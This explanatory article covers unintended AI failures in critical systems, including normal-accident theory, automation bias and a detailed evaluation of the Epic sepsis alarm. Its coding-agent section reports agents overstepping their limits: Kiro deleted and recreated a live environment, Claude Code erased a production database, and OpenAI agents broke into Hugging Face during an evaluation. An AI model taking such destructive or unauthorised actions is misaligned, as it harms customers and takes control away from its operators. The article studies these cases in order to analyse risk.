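# Accidents, emergent failures and lasting vulnerabilities in critical systems that depend on AI

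## How dependence on AI creates risk without anyone intending harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises images, predicts events, writes text or plans actions, mostly by applying patterns learned from large amounts of data. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse, banks to screen payments, car companies to steer vehicles and armed forces to sort intelligence. Each of these uses can cause serious harm even when nobody attacks the system or wants anyone hurt. Research on such failures comes partly from the young field of AI safety and partly from the study of industrial disasters, where researchers developed the main ideas by studying nuclear plants and aircraft decades before today's kind of AI existed.

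A critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cut off a service that society needs, such as power, payments, transport or medical care. Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that most AI still did lower-stakes work such as ranking news feeds and targeting advertisements. But they warned that governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to put the same fragile technology into power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons.

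A system is AI-dependent when it cannot deliver its normal service, or recover it quickly, without an AI component. A rough test is to imagine switching the component off today. If a clinic loses the program that drafts its letters, the doctors can type their own, which takes longer, so the clinic used AI without depending on it. If a bank loses its fraud model and has no other way to screen millions of payments a day, it must let them all through or hold them all back. The people, equipment or procedure that take over when the AI component is unavailable or wrong are called the fallback. If the fallback can carry the full load, the system is not AI-dependent, however much AI it contains.

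The difference matters because the simplest remedy when a machine goes wrong is to switch it off. Once people depend on the machine, switching it off is either impossible or as harmful as the fault. Dependence can also develop without anybody choosing it. Arnold and Toner point to COBOL, a programming language first used in 1960 that airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still rely on. They thought the machine learning models of 2020 (programs that learn from data) could easily stay in use just as long.

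### Three kinds of unintended harm

Harm that nobody intends can come about in at least three ways.

- Accident risk is the risk that an AI component, or the people using it, does something harmful that nobody intended. Example: an AI program running a power grid overloads a transmission line that needed maintenance, and the lights go out.
- Emergent failure is a failure produced by interaction between parts, each of which may be working as designed. Example: driverless taxis each stop out of caution during a power cut and together block the streets, as in San Francisco in December 2025.
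- Transformative risk is the risk that reliance on AI changes skills, institutions or the pace of work so that new failures become possible and reversal becomes costly. Example: staff who no longer practise a task by hand cannot take it over when the software stops.

This threefold division is a working arrangement; no established taxonomy exists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviews many competing schemes, including one with two types of existential risk, one with four categories and one with six, and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The better-known grouping in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Accident risk fits fairly well under malfunctions, and much of transformative risk fits under systemic risks, which include threats to human autonomy.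 Emergent failure is named separately partly because it has no obvious place in that scheme, since it can happen without any malfunction and its damage need not spread across society.

### Misuse, accident and structure

All three differ from misuse in that nobody wanted the harm. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose by using or attacking an AI system. In an accident, nobody wanted the component to do what it did. In an emergent failure, each party may have got exactly what it wanted from its own part. In the transformative case, people wanted the convenience and gave little thought to what they were giving up.

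The same kind of technical flaw can enable an attack or cause an accident. Arnold and Toner recall an experiment in which researchers made advanced computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. They then describe a fictional scenario in which a similar weakness causes harm without an attacker. A maker of driverless taxis trains its cars to brake when they detect a face close to the windshield. City buses start carrying advertisements with a singer's portrait, and the cars brake sharply whenever a bus comes near, causing thousands of collisions. The scenario shows why looking only for malicious acts would miss some of the harm such a weakness can cause.

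AI failures without malice also seem to be common. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In two of the eight, the malice was attributed to a program, such as a video-game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower human players, so people meant harm in six at most. This ratio is weak evidence because the count is five years old and a database of failures will tend to miss successful frauds.

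For a time, writers on AI policy divided risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, where either a person abused the technology or a system behaved in an unintended way. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. Their counter-example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn defensive fears into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, they contributed to serious harm even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them.

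Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a structural perspective to catch such cases. Structural risk comes from how a technology shapes incentives and the wider environment, rather than from one faulty system or one ill-meaning user. A danger is structural if it would have been about the same had one reckless engineer or malicious user been replaced. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

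Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI and the environment in which it is used influence each other. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. Existing pressures can also shape AI. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a person. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

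The death was an accident by the definition above, because nobody wanted it. Yet the engineers, under pressure from their superiors, had made a choice whose danger was not hard to see. Many real cases similarly involve some mixture of ill will, incompetence and bad incentives, and sorting them into categories can become pointless. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the sorting is also harmful. His main concern is "x-risk", or existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He objects that "accident" suggests something unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain, when hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He instead expects negligence, in which somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large private gain.

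The replies to Krueger's post are mostly about what the word "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the 1979 near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and assigned a good deal of blame, and no one found the title odd. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it sounds as if no particular person or firm was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but feared that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Byrnes and Shah seem to have the better case about the word, since engineers and air-crash investigators use "accident" for any unplanned loss and then look for fault. But Krueger has the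 better case about the dichotomy, and Byrnes eventually agreed with him that the two categories do not divide up existential risk well.

The distinction still has a practical use, because intentional and unintentional harm call for different remedies. A commenter called zeshen gave the example of guns: better safety protocols help when an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, but do nothing about a school shooting. Chin's later paper applies the same reasoning to AI. It lists checks on customers' identity, detection of malicious use and stronger security against intentional harm, and better accountability and analysis of why incidents happened against unintentional harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that supplied the power-grid example above and counts Dafoe among its authors, also groups risks by the remedies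 they need. Its four areas are misuse; misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes; and structural risks. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps, and that a mixed case needs remedies from each area it touches.

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a borderline case because the result was plainly unintended, yet *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed earlier warning signs. Experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed over whether "rogue" was the right word.

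It seems best to ask about intent first, because the answer narrows the choice of remedies, and then to ask about incentives whatever the answer was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed something close to this. They offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accidents and misuse, and they applied it to the Uber crash, which others had treated as an accident.

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent them as effectively as it prevents human mistakes. They also think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. However, they count harm as severe only if it affects humanity as a whole, and a regional blackout or a year of missed diagnoses falls far below that threshold. They also define a mistake as a short run of outputs from one system that directly causes harm,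 which is the kind of fault that tests of that system are most likely to find.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing the components of a system is not enough to show that the system is safe. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) Benchmarks, bias tests and tests of resistance to disturbed inputs all assess a component. The paper treats good results on them as necessary, but argues that safe components can still make an unsafe system because accidents also come from how components, operators and managers interact.

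### Normal accidents

The best-known version of this idea comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Several small faults and human errors, none remarkable alone, had combined to cause the accident. Perrow concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

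Perrow held that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such events. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in unfamiliar or unplanned ways, so that operators either cannot see what is happening or cannot make sense of it in time. It defines tight coupling as a connection between parts that leaves little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. The two can occur separately. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can step in for a professor who falls ill. Rail transport is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a fairly predictable sequence. A nuclear plant has both properties, so a minor fault can set off others faster than the staff can work out what is wrong.

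As Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it is an inevitable result of how the system is built, not because it is frequent. He distinguished it from an ordinary component failure by asking whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. He also thought that backups and safety devices could make things worse, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, which engineers had installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Perrow therefore concluded that people should not build systems of this type where an accident would be catastrophic.

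Perrow wrote mainly about small failures that combine. Dulac and colleagues add that parts can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed. Emergent failure covers both cases, so the term is broader than Perrow's "normal accident".

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) argued that AI systems were already complex in Perrow's sense. Early machine translation worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each one before passing it on. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, without those checkpoints. The paper judged the AI of the day to be loosely coupled, since few systems then fed one model's output straight into another, but it placed future AI near nuclear plants on Perrow's chart. As a simple way to keep systems loosely coupled, it proposed making the user confirm an action before a language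 model could operate a car's brakes or steering.

Their estimate of coupling soon became outdated. By early 2026, a major aim of developers was to build agents that plan and use other software to finish a task, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Such agents pass their output directly to other programs, and requiring a person to confirm their actions defeats much of the purpose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) examines groups of these agents and usefully distinguishes unintended behaviour that only makes the group inefficient or faulty from unintended behaviour that damages the world around it.

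Still, Perrow's theory of normal accidents does not apply to a system just because it has an AI component. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies the theory to a particular deployment should explain which interactions matter there and how. Without that explanation, almost any failure could be called a "normal accident" after the event. The paper also notes that dividing responsibility among developers, managers, operators and regulators can provide useful checks if roles are clear, but becomes a weakness when no one is responsible for consequential work.

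### The reply from high-reliability research

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Paul Schulman, of the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organisations had far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory would suggest. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how they studied air traffic control, the power operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Over three years, team members went to sea for five to ten days at a time to watch crews work and learn their jobs. They were most struck by the constant doubt inside these organisations about whether existing practice would be good enough. Later work in this tradition listed other shared habits, including frequent simulation training, backups, and authority for people on the spot to act within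 a strong common culture. If these habits explain the low number of disasters, good organisation can hold off the accidents that Perrow called inevitable.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley researchers chose their cases for properties they expected reliable organisations to have, and never meant them as a sample. More damagingly, Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations were neither very complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few connections between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct an error. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work.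 Perrow would therefore have expected these organisations to be reliable.

Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he reached it by treating backups as the only engineering route to safety. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen its connections. They can prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do when they fit lifeboats to a ship.

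One attempt to reconcile Perrow's view with high-reliability research considers how organisations change over time. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Samir Shrivastava and two co-authors proposed that an organisation can be highly reliable for years while its daily practice drifts from written procedure, and that a sudden demand then requires close coordination for which its people are no longer ready. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) summarises Perrow's objection that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has run, and that accidents will happen whether or not managers follow high-reliability practices. Work on AI has nevertheless taken up the idea of drift. Research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* described how each breach of a safety rule that ends without disaster makes the next one seem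 normal, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that this is now happening in AI development.

The habits of reliable organisations worked where the technology was stable and the staff understood it almost completely. Large AI models meet neither condition, because developers replace them often and nobody can yet fully explain why one produced a given output. Vigilance and training are still worth having, but the more transferable lesson is probably the one from air traffic control, where safety came from slack deliberately built into the system. Slack is also what operators are most tempted to remove after buying AI to make a service faster.

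### Shared weaknesses, cascades and automation bias

Engineers often estimate the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances that each safeguard will fail. If two safeguards each fail on one day in a thousand, and do so independently, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if both rely on the same AI model, a single unusual input can make both fail, so they can fail together as often as one day in a thousand. This is called common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a weakness. In a cascade, by contrast, a failure in one part causes failures in the parts that depend on it.

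One event can include both a common-mode failure and a cascade. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world. The machines failed together because they all ran the same program, and then the transport networks and financial markets that relied on them broke down. Kroll and colleagues use the case to show that knowing the components is not enough, and they note that this was conventional software. A widely used AI model could create the same risk, because many systems would depend on it.

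The safeguard that organisations most often put behind an AI component is a person, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to heise's coverage of the *AI Safety Report 2026*, this happens even when there are contradictions. Kroll and colleagues draw on research from 1983 which found that people who only supervise an automatic process grow complacent and lose track of what it is doing, which leaves them badly placed to step in when needed. This explains the bias better than laziness does. Uber's test car had a safety driver, and footage from inside the car showed lapses in the driver's ability to act as a backstop. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

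Automation bias also makes the multiplication above invalid. A human check lowers the risk only to the extent that the person notices errors the machine has missed. A nurse who reads the same screen as everyone else, has no separate information about the patient and has seen the program be right several hundred times will usually be wrong when the program is wrong, so the hospital's two safeguards give little more protection than one.

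## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection in which organs begin to fail. According to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Hundreds of US hospitals therefore run software that scans each patient's record and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. The Epic Sepsis Model is among the most widely used. Several independent teams have measured its performance, so it is an unusually well-documented example of how a single AI component can fall short.

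Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes medical records software, released the model in 2018 after building it from the pooled records of three health care organisations, which it did not name. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The "penalty" keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the training data. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. The alert appears on the clinician's screen and prompts them to consider treatment, but they still have to examine the patient and decide.

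### Missed cases and false alarms

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

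Two other measures better describe how an alarm performs on a ward. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the alarm flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. With the threshold set at six, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays.

In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It raises about 180 alerts, 157 of them for patients without sepsis, so only about one alert in eight is correct. By the study's exact counts, an alert raises a patient's estimated risk from 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 5%, so neither should change a doctor's mind very much.

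Lowering the alarm threshold catches more sepsis cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both missed cases and false alarms, a hospital needs a model that better ranks patients by their risk of sepsis.

False alarms also reduce the value of correct ones through alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to warnings after many have proved wrong. If seven alerts in eight are false, a busy nurse has good reason to dismiss the next one quickly. The correct alerts were also less useful than they might seem, because most of the flagged patients with sepsis received antibiotics in time and only 183 did not. The alarm might therefore have sped up treatment for only one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

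Wong, Otles and colleagues counted alerts in past records and did not observe tired nurses or trace any deaths to the model. A case the model misses does harm only if the staff miss it too. They are more likely to miss it if they take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias, or if they have lost practice at recognising sepsis themselves.

### Different definitions and different patients

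Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But he said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to a health system or its patients.

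The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of the model on one set of patients using three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also cite a test of the original model that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. Some of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's therefore probably came from using different definitions.

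Some of it may also have come from distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The patients may differ, or the staff may work differently. If one hospital gives a certain antibiotic mainly for suspected sepsis and another gives it routinely before surgery, the same entry in the record means different things, but a formula with fixed weights gives it the same weight in both.

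Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the same definition of sepsis at four US health systems, and the original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some hospitals also have patients whose sepsis is harder to predict, so shift need not explain the whole range. But the range does mean that Michigan's 0.63 was near the low end of the model's performance, and that a hospital could not know its own AUC without measuring it.

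Other sepsis software has had similar trouble. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to use TREWScore in a new setting but ran into differences in the patients, the available inputs and the definition of the outcome. A shift can also go unnoticed when the AUC stays stable. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Epic model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups.

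### Inputs that reveal what doctors already suspect

Kamran and colleagues investigated a different weakness, called label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, often hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so the doctor's order could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

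To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the model's AUC three times for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later scores.

- With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a common blood test when doctors suspect sepsis), it was 0.47, which is no better than chance.

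An alarm would be most useful in the last of these situations, but there the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases. About 5% of its flags were right, which is about what choosing patients at random would have achieved, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. If so, the alarm was a poor second safeguard, because it tended to fail unless doctors had already noticed the problem.

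Leakage probably does not account for the whole decline. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they removed scores generated after the first order. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the decline might have happened without any leakage.

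Epic replied, in the same Becker's article, that other organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a health system turned on the alerts. They warn that the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

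### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems mentioned above. The new version did better at every site. When they set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's flags were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

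Staff could see the new alerts during this test, and the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert that led a doctor to order both could help create the case that the model seemed to have predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC did not fall when they removed scores produced after the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores produced after the first lactate order. Some leakage, or at least some difficulty with early prediction, therefore remains.

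In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three Massachusetts hospitals without adjusting it to local records. The table gives the results per hospital stay or visit.

| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
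| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Revised, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version finds far more of the cases, but most of its flags are still false, mainly because sepsis is so rare that even a modest error rate among patients without it produces more false alarms than there are cases. Only about 3% of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' sample involved sepsis, or 29 per 1,000. The model flags 24 of those 29 patients, but it also flags 19% of the other 971, which adds about 188 false alarms.

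The recent AUCs also look better partly because the samples include many easy cases. Two-thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the definition of sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that even counting by patient overstates the alarm's performance. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff deal with alerts one at a time without knowing what will happen next. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from six to 24. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off to reduce alert fatigue,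 but this can cause missed cases. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

### Systems with better evidence

Whether patients benefit from an alarm matters more than its accuracy, but few researchers have measured the benefit. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covered 11 studies of sepsis alarms, and only three examined how care or patient outcomes changed after hospitals introduced an alarm. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

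Another study examined TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the study found fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics. The article gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design the system, but it says TREWS and Epic's model differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to one cause. The study followed patients in routine care without assigning them at random, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

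In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026), which Medical Device Network describes as part of the TREWS platform. In a test at four hospitals, the alarm flagged 185 of 233 patient visits with sepsis, or 79.4%. This missed the target set in advance, which required the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80%, but the FDA cleared the alarm based on its overall performance. About 12% of its flags were correct, a rate similar to that of Epic's alarm.

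Company officials call the device the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, CIDRAP reported in *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The main test results do not establish that it detects sepsis this early. A flag counted as a success if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, and the device's inputs include medications and requests for specialist advice, which may reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Repeating Kamran and colleagues' test on this device would show how much it adds to what doctors already know.

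### Replacing an alarm already in use

In August 2025, almost three years after releasing the second version, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used it and more than 100 still used the weaker original. To adopt the second version, Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits.

Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, side by side, before relying on either, but they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. Doctors can still diagnose sepsis without software, so the hospitals were less dependent than a bank with no other way to screen payments, but their dependence still ruled out the cleanest test of how well the alarm worked.

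## AI coding agents and the Amazon service interruptions of 2025 and 2026

A coding agent can carry out its own plan, whereas the sepsis alarm can only advise a clinician, who still has to order the treatment. The agent is a program built on a language model. Given an instruction such as "fix this error", it reads the relevant code, plans a series of steps, and then edits files and runs commands to complete them. If it has access to a live service, one that customers are using, those commands can change or delete parts of the service within seconds.

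### How an agent gets permission to change a live service

People control a coding agent through the tool's own settings and through access rights. The settings determine whether the agent asks the user before it runs a command. As Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require it to ask before certain actions, but some let it run unattended to save time. Access rights determine what a command can do once the agent has sent it. An engineer usually works under a "role", a named set of rights such as reading a database or deleting a server. The cloud provider's software checks each command against the role in the same way whether a person typed it or a program generated it.

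Nolan describes a case in which both controls were loose. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with the cloud provider's help. He later wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

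A company can also require a second engineer to approve any change to a live service. Someone who did not plan the change may notice that it will delete something important. Approval takes time, so people are tempted to exempt small or urgent repairs.

### The interruption of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out the computers and storage behind many other companies' websites. In July 2025 it launched a coding agent called Kiro, which it sells to customers and uses itself. Most of the public account of what Kiro did that December comes from *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article that relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

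By their account, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings on which a service runs. The plan went ahead, and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), an independent analyst of AWS, describes the action as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds a service's infrastructure from a written template. Engineers routinely do this with test copies of a service, where a temporary outage does little harm.

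AWS normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it here. Rosner-Uddin's sources said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer's role allowed changes to the live system without review, Kiro's changes needed no review either.

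The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. In a statement to The Decoder, published in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon said the interruption affected one of its two regions in mainland China. It added that it had 39 regions worldwide, that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Quinn objects that Amazon understated the event, because Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's separate Chinese operation. Even on Quinn's account, the effect was that customers in China could not check their spending for half a day. Nobody was in danger, and Cost Explorer is not a critical system in the sense used here.

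For comparison, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and many other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, as Engadget noted in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The December event is worth studying because an agent with similar permissions over a more important system could do far more damage.

### "User error" or "AI error"

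Amazon replied that the interruption was "user error, not AI error". It said that someone had misconfigured the access controls, that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon and Rosner-Uddin mostly disagree about which fact to call the cause. Rosner-Uddin also reported the excessive permissions and the missing approval, and Amazon's public replies do not deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

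A counterfactual test can identify the necessary causes of the outage. A factor was a necessary cause if the outage would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged.

Kiro's plan to delete a live environment and the excess permission in the engineer's role were both necessary causes of the Cost Explorer outage. If Kiro had planned a smaller repair, such as correcting one setting, nobody would have used the extra permission, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. If the role had not allowed Kiro to delete a live environment, AWS's software would have rejected the command, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up unless Kiro had found another way to delete the environment. The missing approval was probably a third necessary cause, since a colleague who read a plan to delete a live service would probably have stopped it.

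User error and AI error can both be necessary causes of the same interruption, so Amazon is wrong to treat the first as ruling out the second. Amazon is right that any tool with that role could have deleted the environment, but this shows only that the permission was dangerous, and the agent's choice still matters.

It is more useful to ask whether an agent is more likely than a person to make such a choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Nolan cites a study of 470 sets of proposed code changes in which those written by AI had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people. The study is weak evidence about Kiro because it examined code quality rather than decisions about live systems, and because the company behind it, CodeRabbit, sells code review.

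Even if agents err no more often than people, there is also reason to expect trouble when they inherit an engineer's role. A company may give an experienced engineer very broad access rights because it trusts the engineer to use few of them. An agent in the same role gets those rights but lacks the judgement that made them acceptable. In this respect the interruption was partly an emergent failure, since the danger came from combining a role meant for a person with a tool that acts by itself.

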